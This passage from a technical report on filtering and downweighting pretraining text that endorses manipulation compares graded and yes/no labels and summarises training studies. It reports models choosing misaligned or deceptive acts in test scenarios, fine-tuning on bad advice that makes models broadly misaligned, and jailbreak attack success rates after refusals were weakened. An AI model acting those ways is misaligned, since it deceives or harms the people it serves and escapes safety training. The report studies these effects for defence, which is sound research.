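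Llama Guard's low recall isn't evidence against yes/no labels in general, because its makers designed it for chats and it applies its own definition of unsafe, which needn't cover mild swearing or a passing reference to alcohol. Its recall rises with the cut only because the documents still above the cut are worse. But the result does show a practical drawback of a tool that gives only yes or no, since its user has no score threshold to lower when it misses too much.

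Maini and colleagues chose the combined scorer for its recall at a cut of 1, because they wanted to keep unsafe text out of their safer training sets. They add that telling the levels apart might matter more for other projects, in which case the F1 column is a better guide and gte-large comes first. Their choice also fits their practice of rewriting much of the flagged text, since a page flagged by mistake was often rewritten needlessly rather than lost.

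### Which kinds of writing a cut hits

A filter's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across a corpus. The filter with 15% precision has an overall false-positive rate of 5%. But if business and self-help writing made up a tenth of the corpus and accounted for four fifths of the filter's 4,950 mistakes, the filter would wrongly delete about 40% of that writing.

No published study measures which documents a cut removes when the filter targets endorsement of manipulation, but several do so for other filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most extreme figures. Its developers tested the science, code and mathematics pages in their finished training data against MassiveWeb's filtering rules, a standard set many developers apply to web text. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three groups, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. A rule that works tolerably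 on a corpus as a whole can remove most of one kind of writing.

Model-based filters do this to a lesser degree. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced the share of pages about business, film and theatre. To measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from such shifts, Wettig and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu's selection with random pages in the same proportions of topics and formats. A model trained on these pages kept 84% of the average gain on nine benchmarks. When they did the same for the two-class filter, the model kept 35%. An educational filter gets much of its effect from the topics and formats it selects, and a filter for manipulation might similarly remove business advice in general.

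Filters can also treat pages differently depending on who appears in them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the removed sentences that mentioned people listed in Wikidata. One word list removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A toxicity classifier removed 0.9% for women and 0.3% for men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most, but the two quality filters they tested removed more sentences about men. One of these removed 44.6% of sentences about Western men and 33.1% of those about Western women. Perspective API's removal rates hardly differed between the groups. The direction of the imbalance depends on the filter, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

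A cut on manipulation scores could wrongly remove journalism, because Mendu and colleagues' classifier made most of its false alarms on pages that only reported a harm. They also found more news, health and legal pages in FineWeb and C4 than in Common Crawl, which has more shopping sites, so the same cut could wrongly remove more journalism from the two cleaned-up corpora. Fiction is at risk mainly from a low cut, which could remove scenes like C. Any cut will remove some business and self-help pages. Some of those should be removed because they give advice like D and E, but honest guides to selling and negotiating use much the same vocabulary and could be removed too.

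### Checking a cut

A small change in the cut would affect the documents nearest it, so those are the ones to read. A developer can draw a random sample from just above the cut and another from just below it, mix them, and have people label them without seeing the scores. With whole-number levels and a cut at 3, the samples come from levels 3 and 2. Under the cost rule, the share of endorsements should be above the threshold in the upper sample and below it in the lower one. The developer still needs a random sample from the whole range below the cut, which is the only way to find endorsements that scored 0.

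The check should also cover each kind of writing separately. Here are invented results for a threshold of 10%, with 50 documents from each genre on each side of the cut:

| Genre | Endorsements just above the cut | Endorsements just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 13 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Self-help | 10 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Journalism | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Fiction | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All four | 12% | 5.5% |

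The cut suits only self-help, although the totals suggest that it is in the right place. In journalism and fiction, the filter deletes harmless pages near the cut for almost no gain. In business writing, 16% of the documents just below the cut endorse manipulation, so the cut looks too high there. That figure comes from only 50 documents, and the true share could be from about 8% to 29%, so the developer should label more documents before moving the cut.

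This check needs to sort pages by format as well as topic, because A and D are both about business but one is a news report and the other an advice column. Wettig and colleagues trained small classifiers to label a page's topic and format separately, with 24 categories of each, and found that the two were almost independent. When they grouped pages automatically by similarity, the groups followed topic much more closely than format. A developer who used such groups for an audit might put A and D together and not notice that a filter removes both.

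It also helps to look at the removed documents as a group. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares the mix of subjects before filtering, after filtering and among the removed pages. The mix among the removed pages shows a shift most clearly when a filter removes little. If a filter removes 5% of the documents and business writing goes from 10% of the corpus to 8%, the change is easy to overlook, but nearly half of the removed documents are business writing.

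If the genres differ a lot, the developer can give each its own cut. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses classifiers to pick out science, education, technology and medicine documents and treats them separately, because their quality scores follow a different pattern. Wettig and colleagues went further and set a token quota for each combination of topic and format, which in effect gave each combination its own cut. The quotas raised the average benchmark result from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% for the two-class filter.

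Quotas would be a mistake for manipulation, because taking a fixed share of removals from every genre would delete recipes just to fill the quota. Sales manuals should lose more pages than recipes if they contain more endorsements. The share of real endorsements among pages scoring just above the cut should be the same in every genre, so that a page of fiction and a page of business advice are removed on equally strong evidence.

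## Removing, downweighting and what trained models show

Filtering at a fixed cutoff keeps one document in full and removes another that scored only slightly higher. Downweighting avoids this jump by giving doubtful or mildly harmful documents less influence on the model without removing them. Grades seem well suited to downweighting because each level can have its own weight. A developer who only removes documents at a fixed cutoff needs just one boundary. Additional levels cost money to define, label and check, and are worth it only if treating them differently changes how the trained model behaves.

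### Two ways to downweight a document

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and training reduces its total error. With weights, that total is

loss = Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on document *i* and *w*ᵢ is the document's weight. A developer can multiply the error by the weight directly, or can include the document with probability *w*ᵢ and count its error in full. The average contribution to the loss is the same.

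Sampling skips the documents it leaves out, which frees computation for other text, while loss weighting processes every document, even one with a weight near zero. Given 1,000 similar sales guides at a weight of 0.4, sampling trains the model on about 400 of them at full strength, and loss weighting trains it on all 1,000 at 40% strength. The resulting models are probably similar. With a single unusual document, though, sampling either keeps all of it or drops it, so chance decides whether the model trains on it.

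Many corpora already weight documents by repeating them. The corpus Minder and colleagues used repeats some documents two to seven times because its makers rated them highly for quality. A weight for harm has to account for this repetition, since seven copies of a well-written management guide, each weighted at 0.4, still count as 2.8 documents.

### One weight for each level

The simplest rule lowers the weight evenly as the score rises:

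weight = 1 − score/5

The SafeLM classifier's scores for the Dolma 3 mix show what this rule would do to a real corpus.

| Level | Share of documents | Weight | Document weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.8 | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.6 | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.4 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0 points |
| All | 100% | | 8.6 points |

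The rule removes 8.6% of the total document weight, while a cut at 3 removes only 4.7%. About 60% of the weight the rule removes comes from levels 1 and 2, which on the SafeLM rubric cover things like mild swearing and pension tips without a disclaimer. The rule still keeps two fifths of level 3 and a fifth of level 4.

A steeper rule could leave levels 0 to 2 at full weight, halve the weight of level 3 and remove levels 4 and 5. Another option is to set the weight to 1 − (score/5)².

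| Rule | Weights at levels 0 to 5 | Total removed | Share of the loss from levels 1 and 2 | Weight left at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 8.6% | 60% | 27% |
| Squared | 1, 0.96, 0.84, 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 4.3% | 39% | 44% |
| Steep | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3.4% | None | 29% |
| Cut at 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.7% | None | None |

The steep rule keeps about as much text from levels 3 to 5 as the even rule does, and removes less than half as much text overall. But it uses only three different weights, so a three-level rubric would work just as well for it as a six-level one.

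The even rule removes a lot of weight from levels 1 and 2 on the general safety scale because those levels hold 18% of documents. On a scale for endorsement, they might hold very few. If 1% of documents endorsed manipulation, with levels 1 to 5 equally common among them, the even rule and a cut at 3 would each remove 0.6% of the total weight. The even rule would take some of that from mild advice and leave documents at levels 3 to 5 with a fifth of their combined weight.

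### When a partial weight makes sense

Under the cost rule from the discussion of cuts, a partial weight is never the best choice. There, *p* was the probability that a document endorses manipulation, *M* the cost of keeping an endorsement and *W* the cost of losing a harmless document. A document with weight *w* then has an average cost of

*wpM* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)*W*

This is a straight line in *w*, so its lowest point is always at one end. If removing half of a document's weight helps, removing all of it helps twice as much.

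Partial weights need costs that curve. Losing the first few honest negotiation guides hardly matters when thousands remain, while losing the last few might leave the model ignorant of how people negotiate. Suppose the cost of removing a share 1 − *w* from a group of similar documents grows with the square of that share. The second term becomes (1 − *w*)²(1 − *p*)*W*, and setting the slope to zero gives a best weight of

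*w* = 1 − *pM* / (2(1 − *p*)*W*)

or 0 where this is negative. If keeping an endorsement is nine times as bad as losing a harmless document, the old threshold for removal was 10%. The new rule gives a weight of 0.76 to documents with a 5% chance of endorsing manipulation, 0.5 at 10%, and 0 from about 18% upwards. So the weight falls from 1 to 0 over a fairly narrow range, which favours a steep rule over an even one. The square is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how these costs actually curve.

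This argument justifies partial weights for doubtful documents. Mild documents get partial weights only because *M* is smaller for mild advice, and a developer has to know how serious a document is to set *M*.

### A yes/no probability as a weight

A developer with yes/no labels could set the weight to 1 minus the classifier's probability. In the earlier example, the classifier gave the negotiation column (D) a probability of 0.95 and the sales manual (F) 0.70. D would get a weight of 0.05 and F 0.30, so the manual's scripts for exploiting the bereaved would influence the model six times as much as the column's haggling tip.

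Grades correct the order of D and F, but only by a small margin. On the illustrative endorsement scale, D scores 3 and F scores 5, so their expected scores are 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and 0.70 × 5 = 3.5. The even rule turns these into weights of 0.43 and 0.30. The classifier's lower confidence about F cancels most of the difference in seriousness. A developer who wants to remove F and keep D would need a steeper rule or separate labels for stance and seriousness.

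Probabilities from a classifier trained with extra weight on harmful examples would do more damage. With the 100-fold weight described earlier, a kind of page that the judge flags 5% of the time would keep only 16% of its weight. Even an accurate probability makes a poor weight if used directly. A page with an 18% chance of endorsing manipulation would keep 82% of its weight, although removing it is the better choice under the costs in the last example.

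### SafeLM: the strictest filter backfired

The calculations above describe only the corpus. Finding out whether the weights matter requires training models, and Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of their data. They then taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on school maths problems. The maths problems contain nothing harmful, but training on them tends to weaken a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model complied with after this last step.

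| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents from levels 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues made from levels 4 and 5 | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing everything scored above 0 barely lowered overall performance on the standard tests. The model did 1.3 points better on one set of science questions and 2 points worse on the common-sense test PIQA. But it became easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, although a 5-point gap could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The later improvements came from adding text, and the refusal dialogues closely resemble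 the responses that score well on the attack test.

None of these models trained on levels 0 to 2 with only levels 3 to 5 removed, so the results don't show whether levels 1 and 2 did any harm or were material the model needed. A yes/no flag for anything unsafe could have produced the score-0 corpus. Maini and colleagues otherwise used the grades only to choose between rewriting and refusal dialogues for unsafe documents, and they didn't compare this with treating all unsafe documents the same way.

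The result is a reason for caution about removing all discussion of manipulation along with the endorsements, because a model that has never read about con men might be worse at recognising a request to write a con. However, the attack tests covered harmful requests in general, and a model can refuse those and still include a manipulative tip in ordinary career advice.

### Ignoring harmful documents, or commenting on them

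Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For their Filtered model, they left documents scoring 3 or higher in the training batches but gave every token in them a loss weight of 0. It was therefore trained on the other documents in the same order as the unfiltered model, and learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. They trained other models on the harmful documents in full, together with short ethical comments that a language model had written on those documents and on an equal amount of harmless text.

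The commented models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than both the unfiltered and the Filtered model. Including the comments throughout pretraining also improved models' choices in moral dilemmas, while filtering did not. Models trained this way picked a risky action, such as deceiving people, less often than the unfiltered model, by about 18 percentage points in the version Minder and colleagues compared directly.

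The researchers also ranked 16 values by how much each model favoured them in the dilemmas, and compared the rankings with the written principles behind the comments. The two models trained with comments from the start put 75% and 65% of value pairs in the order the principles implied, compared with 50% expected by chance. All the others, including the unfiltered and Filtered models, scored 28% to 32%. With only 16 values, no single model's result differs significantly from chance, but the Filtered model showed no movement towards the commented ones.

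One of their tests has 678 questions covering 35 principles, one of which rejects exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme, and the model can sign everyone up automatically, give them a gift first, shame them with their neighbours' example, or share the data and let them choose. Only the last option follows the principle. Models trained on the comments from the start scored highest on the test overall, which is at most indirect evidence about manipulation.

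The classifier's low precision makes this result weak evidence that filtering doesn't work. Most of the documents the Filtered model ignored were probably harmless, as the re-check by a stronger model suggested. The filter may also have missed much of the serious material. If one in 1,000 of the unchecked documents below level 3 were severe, ignoring levels 3 to 5 would have covered only 29% of the severe documents in the corpus. A model trained without a lot of spam and web-address records, but with much of the harmful text, should behave much like an unfiltered one.

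The classifier's low precision did little to make the comments less effective, because half of the commented text was harmless by design. In smaller trial runs, models did worse when only the harmful or only the harmless documents had comments. The comparison is therefore between a method that needs an accurate classifier and one that doesn't.

The result of another of these trial runs, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is harder to explain by low precision. The model learned from the comments but not from the harmful documents themselves. It did about as well as an unfiltered model on the test of principles, so it lost most of the benefit of the comments. Perhaps a comment on a fraud teaches more when the model also learns from the description of the fraud. This was a single small run, but together with the SafeLM result it gives developers some reason to add a response to harmful text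 rather than remove the text.

### Filtering text about AI

In Tice and colleagues' study, filtering by itself clearly helped. Their blocklist gave a yes/no label and flagged writing about AI whether or not that writing approved of misbehaviour. They then repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total at 500 billion tokens.

They also generated stories, articles and lectures in which an AI system faces a tempting choice and acts well, and added them to unfiltered data at about 1% of tokens. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model chose the misaligned act. The generated texts covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

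| Training data | Questions with matching texts | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering and adding positive text together gave results comparable to adding the positive text alone, even though filtering by itself had improved results on the first set by 14 points. If manipulation works the same way, choosing between a graded and a yes/no filter may matter less than whether the developer also adds examples of honest advice.

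Tice and colleagues also found that adding text about AI behaving badly raised the misaligned choices on the first set from 45% to 51%. But after the usual training in helpfulness and safety, that model chose misaligned acts less often than the unfiltered one. They suggest that the early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The effect of a harmful document can apparently reverse between the end of pretraining and the finished model, so it is risky to choose document weights from tests of a pretrained model alone.

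The analogy with manipulation has limits. Writing about AI may affect a model partly because the model learns to treat it as a description of itself, and a negotiation column has no obvious equivalent effect.

### Does a document's grade predict its effect?

Weighting documents by seriousness relies on the assumption that more serious documents harm the model more. Two studies test a similar assumption, both in fine-tuning, which follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more specialised dataset.

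Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on about 5,900 examples of bad advice. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. After a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on bad career advice, a judge model rated 45% of its responses to 44 test prompts as misaligned.

They then estimated each example's influence from its gradient, the direction in which the example would push the model's weights during training. An example counts as influential if it pushes in roughly the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each version.

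| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that labels requests and answers as harmful or not, labelled every example unsafe, so its yes/no labels couldn't separate them. Its underlying probabilities could still rank the examples by harm to some extent. When the researchers split the data into tenths by these probabilities and trained on each tenth separately, the tenths rated more harmful tended to produce more misaligned models, though the trend was mostly weaker than for influence. But removing the examples with the highest probabilities achieved nothing here.

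Yes/no labels did better at their intended task of separating good examples from bad. In a mix of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), and filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate.

Paulo and colleagues also had a judge model rate the examples with a rubric covering how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and confident the advice was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influence was moderately related to wrongness and overconfidence. They did not single out harm or vulnerability, the two ratings closest to seriousness. Choosing training examples by the rubric also changed the model less than choosing them by influence. On this evidence, a grade for seriousness could be a rather poor guide to which documents matter most. F, for example, might affect a model less than a management guide that is confidently wrong throughout.

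A document's influence also depends on the model. For career and educational advice, influence estimates were negatively correlated between some pairs of models but correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between repeated runs of the same model. No rubric could predict effects that differ so much between models, although filtering with another model's estimates still worked to some extent.

One result is evidence against mild downweighting. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it, while training on 1% had little effect. If pretraining worked the same way, halving the weight of harmful documents would accomplish nothing, and only a reduction of well over 90% would matter. Pretraining may work differently, because these models were fine-tuned only on bad advice, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes harmful documents with a great deal of ordinary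 text.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested the SafeLM rubric itself, but only as a baseline. They used Qwen 3 8B to score all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset from 0 to 5 with the rubric, then removed the worst-scoring fifth. In a separate version, they removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of known unsafe answers. They fine-tuned three small models on each version and attacked them with token strings optimised to break down refusals. The figures are attack success rates.

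| Model | All data | Judge's worst fifth removed | Gradient method's worst fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing data by gradient reduced successful attacks by 7 to 11 points and mostly preserved the models' abilities, while removing the same amount by grade made almost no difference. Many of the examples removed by gradient look harmless, such as simple coding tasks, arithmetic told as a story, and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that very direct answers may teach a model to comply at once.

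The result doesn't show that grades in general are useless. Tulu 3 is a clean dataset, and nobody would call anywhere near a fifth of it harmful. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems, so much of what it removed can't have been unsafe in the rubric's sense. It would have more to find in a corpus with many real endorsements. Reddy and colleagues also measured resistance to attacks, which a rubric may predict less well than whether a model will recommend an invented rival bid.

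Gradients could help to check a rubric for manipulation. A developer could collect manipulative answers, use gradients to measure how strongly each document in a sample pushes a model towards them, and see whether documents at level 4 have a stronger effect than those at level 2. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 chips. A pretraining corpus is far larger, but a few hundred thousand scored documents would be enough to compare the levels.

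### The missing comparison

None of these five studies trained matched models on graded and yes/no labels of the same corpus. The earlier comparison of the *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu filters doesn't isolate the effect of label type, because the filters were also built to select different kinds of text. It is therefore still unknown whether graded labels produce a better-behaved model than yes/no labels, for manipulation or for anything else in these studies.

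A direct test would have one judge label the same sample with both a graded scale and yes/no labels, train one classifier on each set of labels, and use each classifier to remove the same number of tokens. To find out whether the middle levels matter, two more models could be trained without text at levels 3 to 5, one with levels 1 and 2 included and one without. Another model should be trained with a random selection of similar text removed, since removing business writing might change a model's advice whether or not that writing was manipulative.

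Minder and colleagues pretrained models at two sizes, and a run took 790 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 6,300 at the larger. Five runs at the smaller size would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, but they could easily miss a real effect. In the moral dilemmas, commenting on documents from the start of pretraining gave an advantage over the unfiltered model of about 2 points at the smaller size and 18 at the larger.
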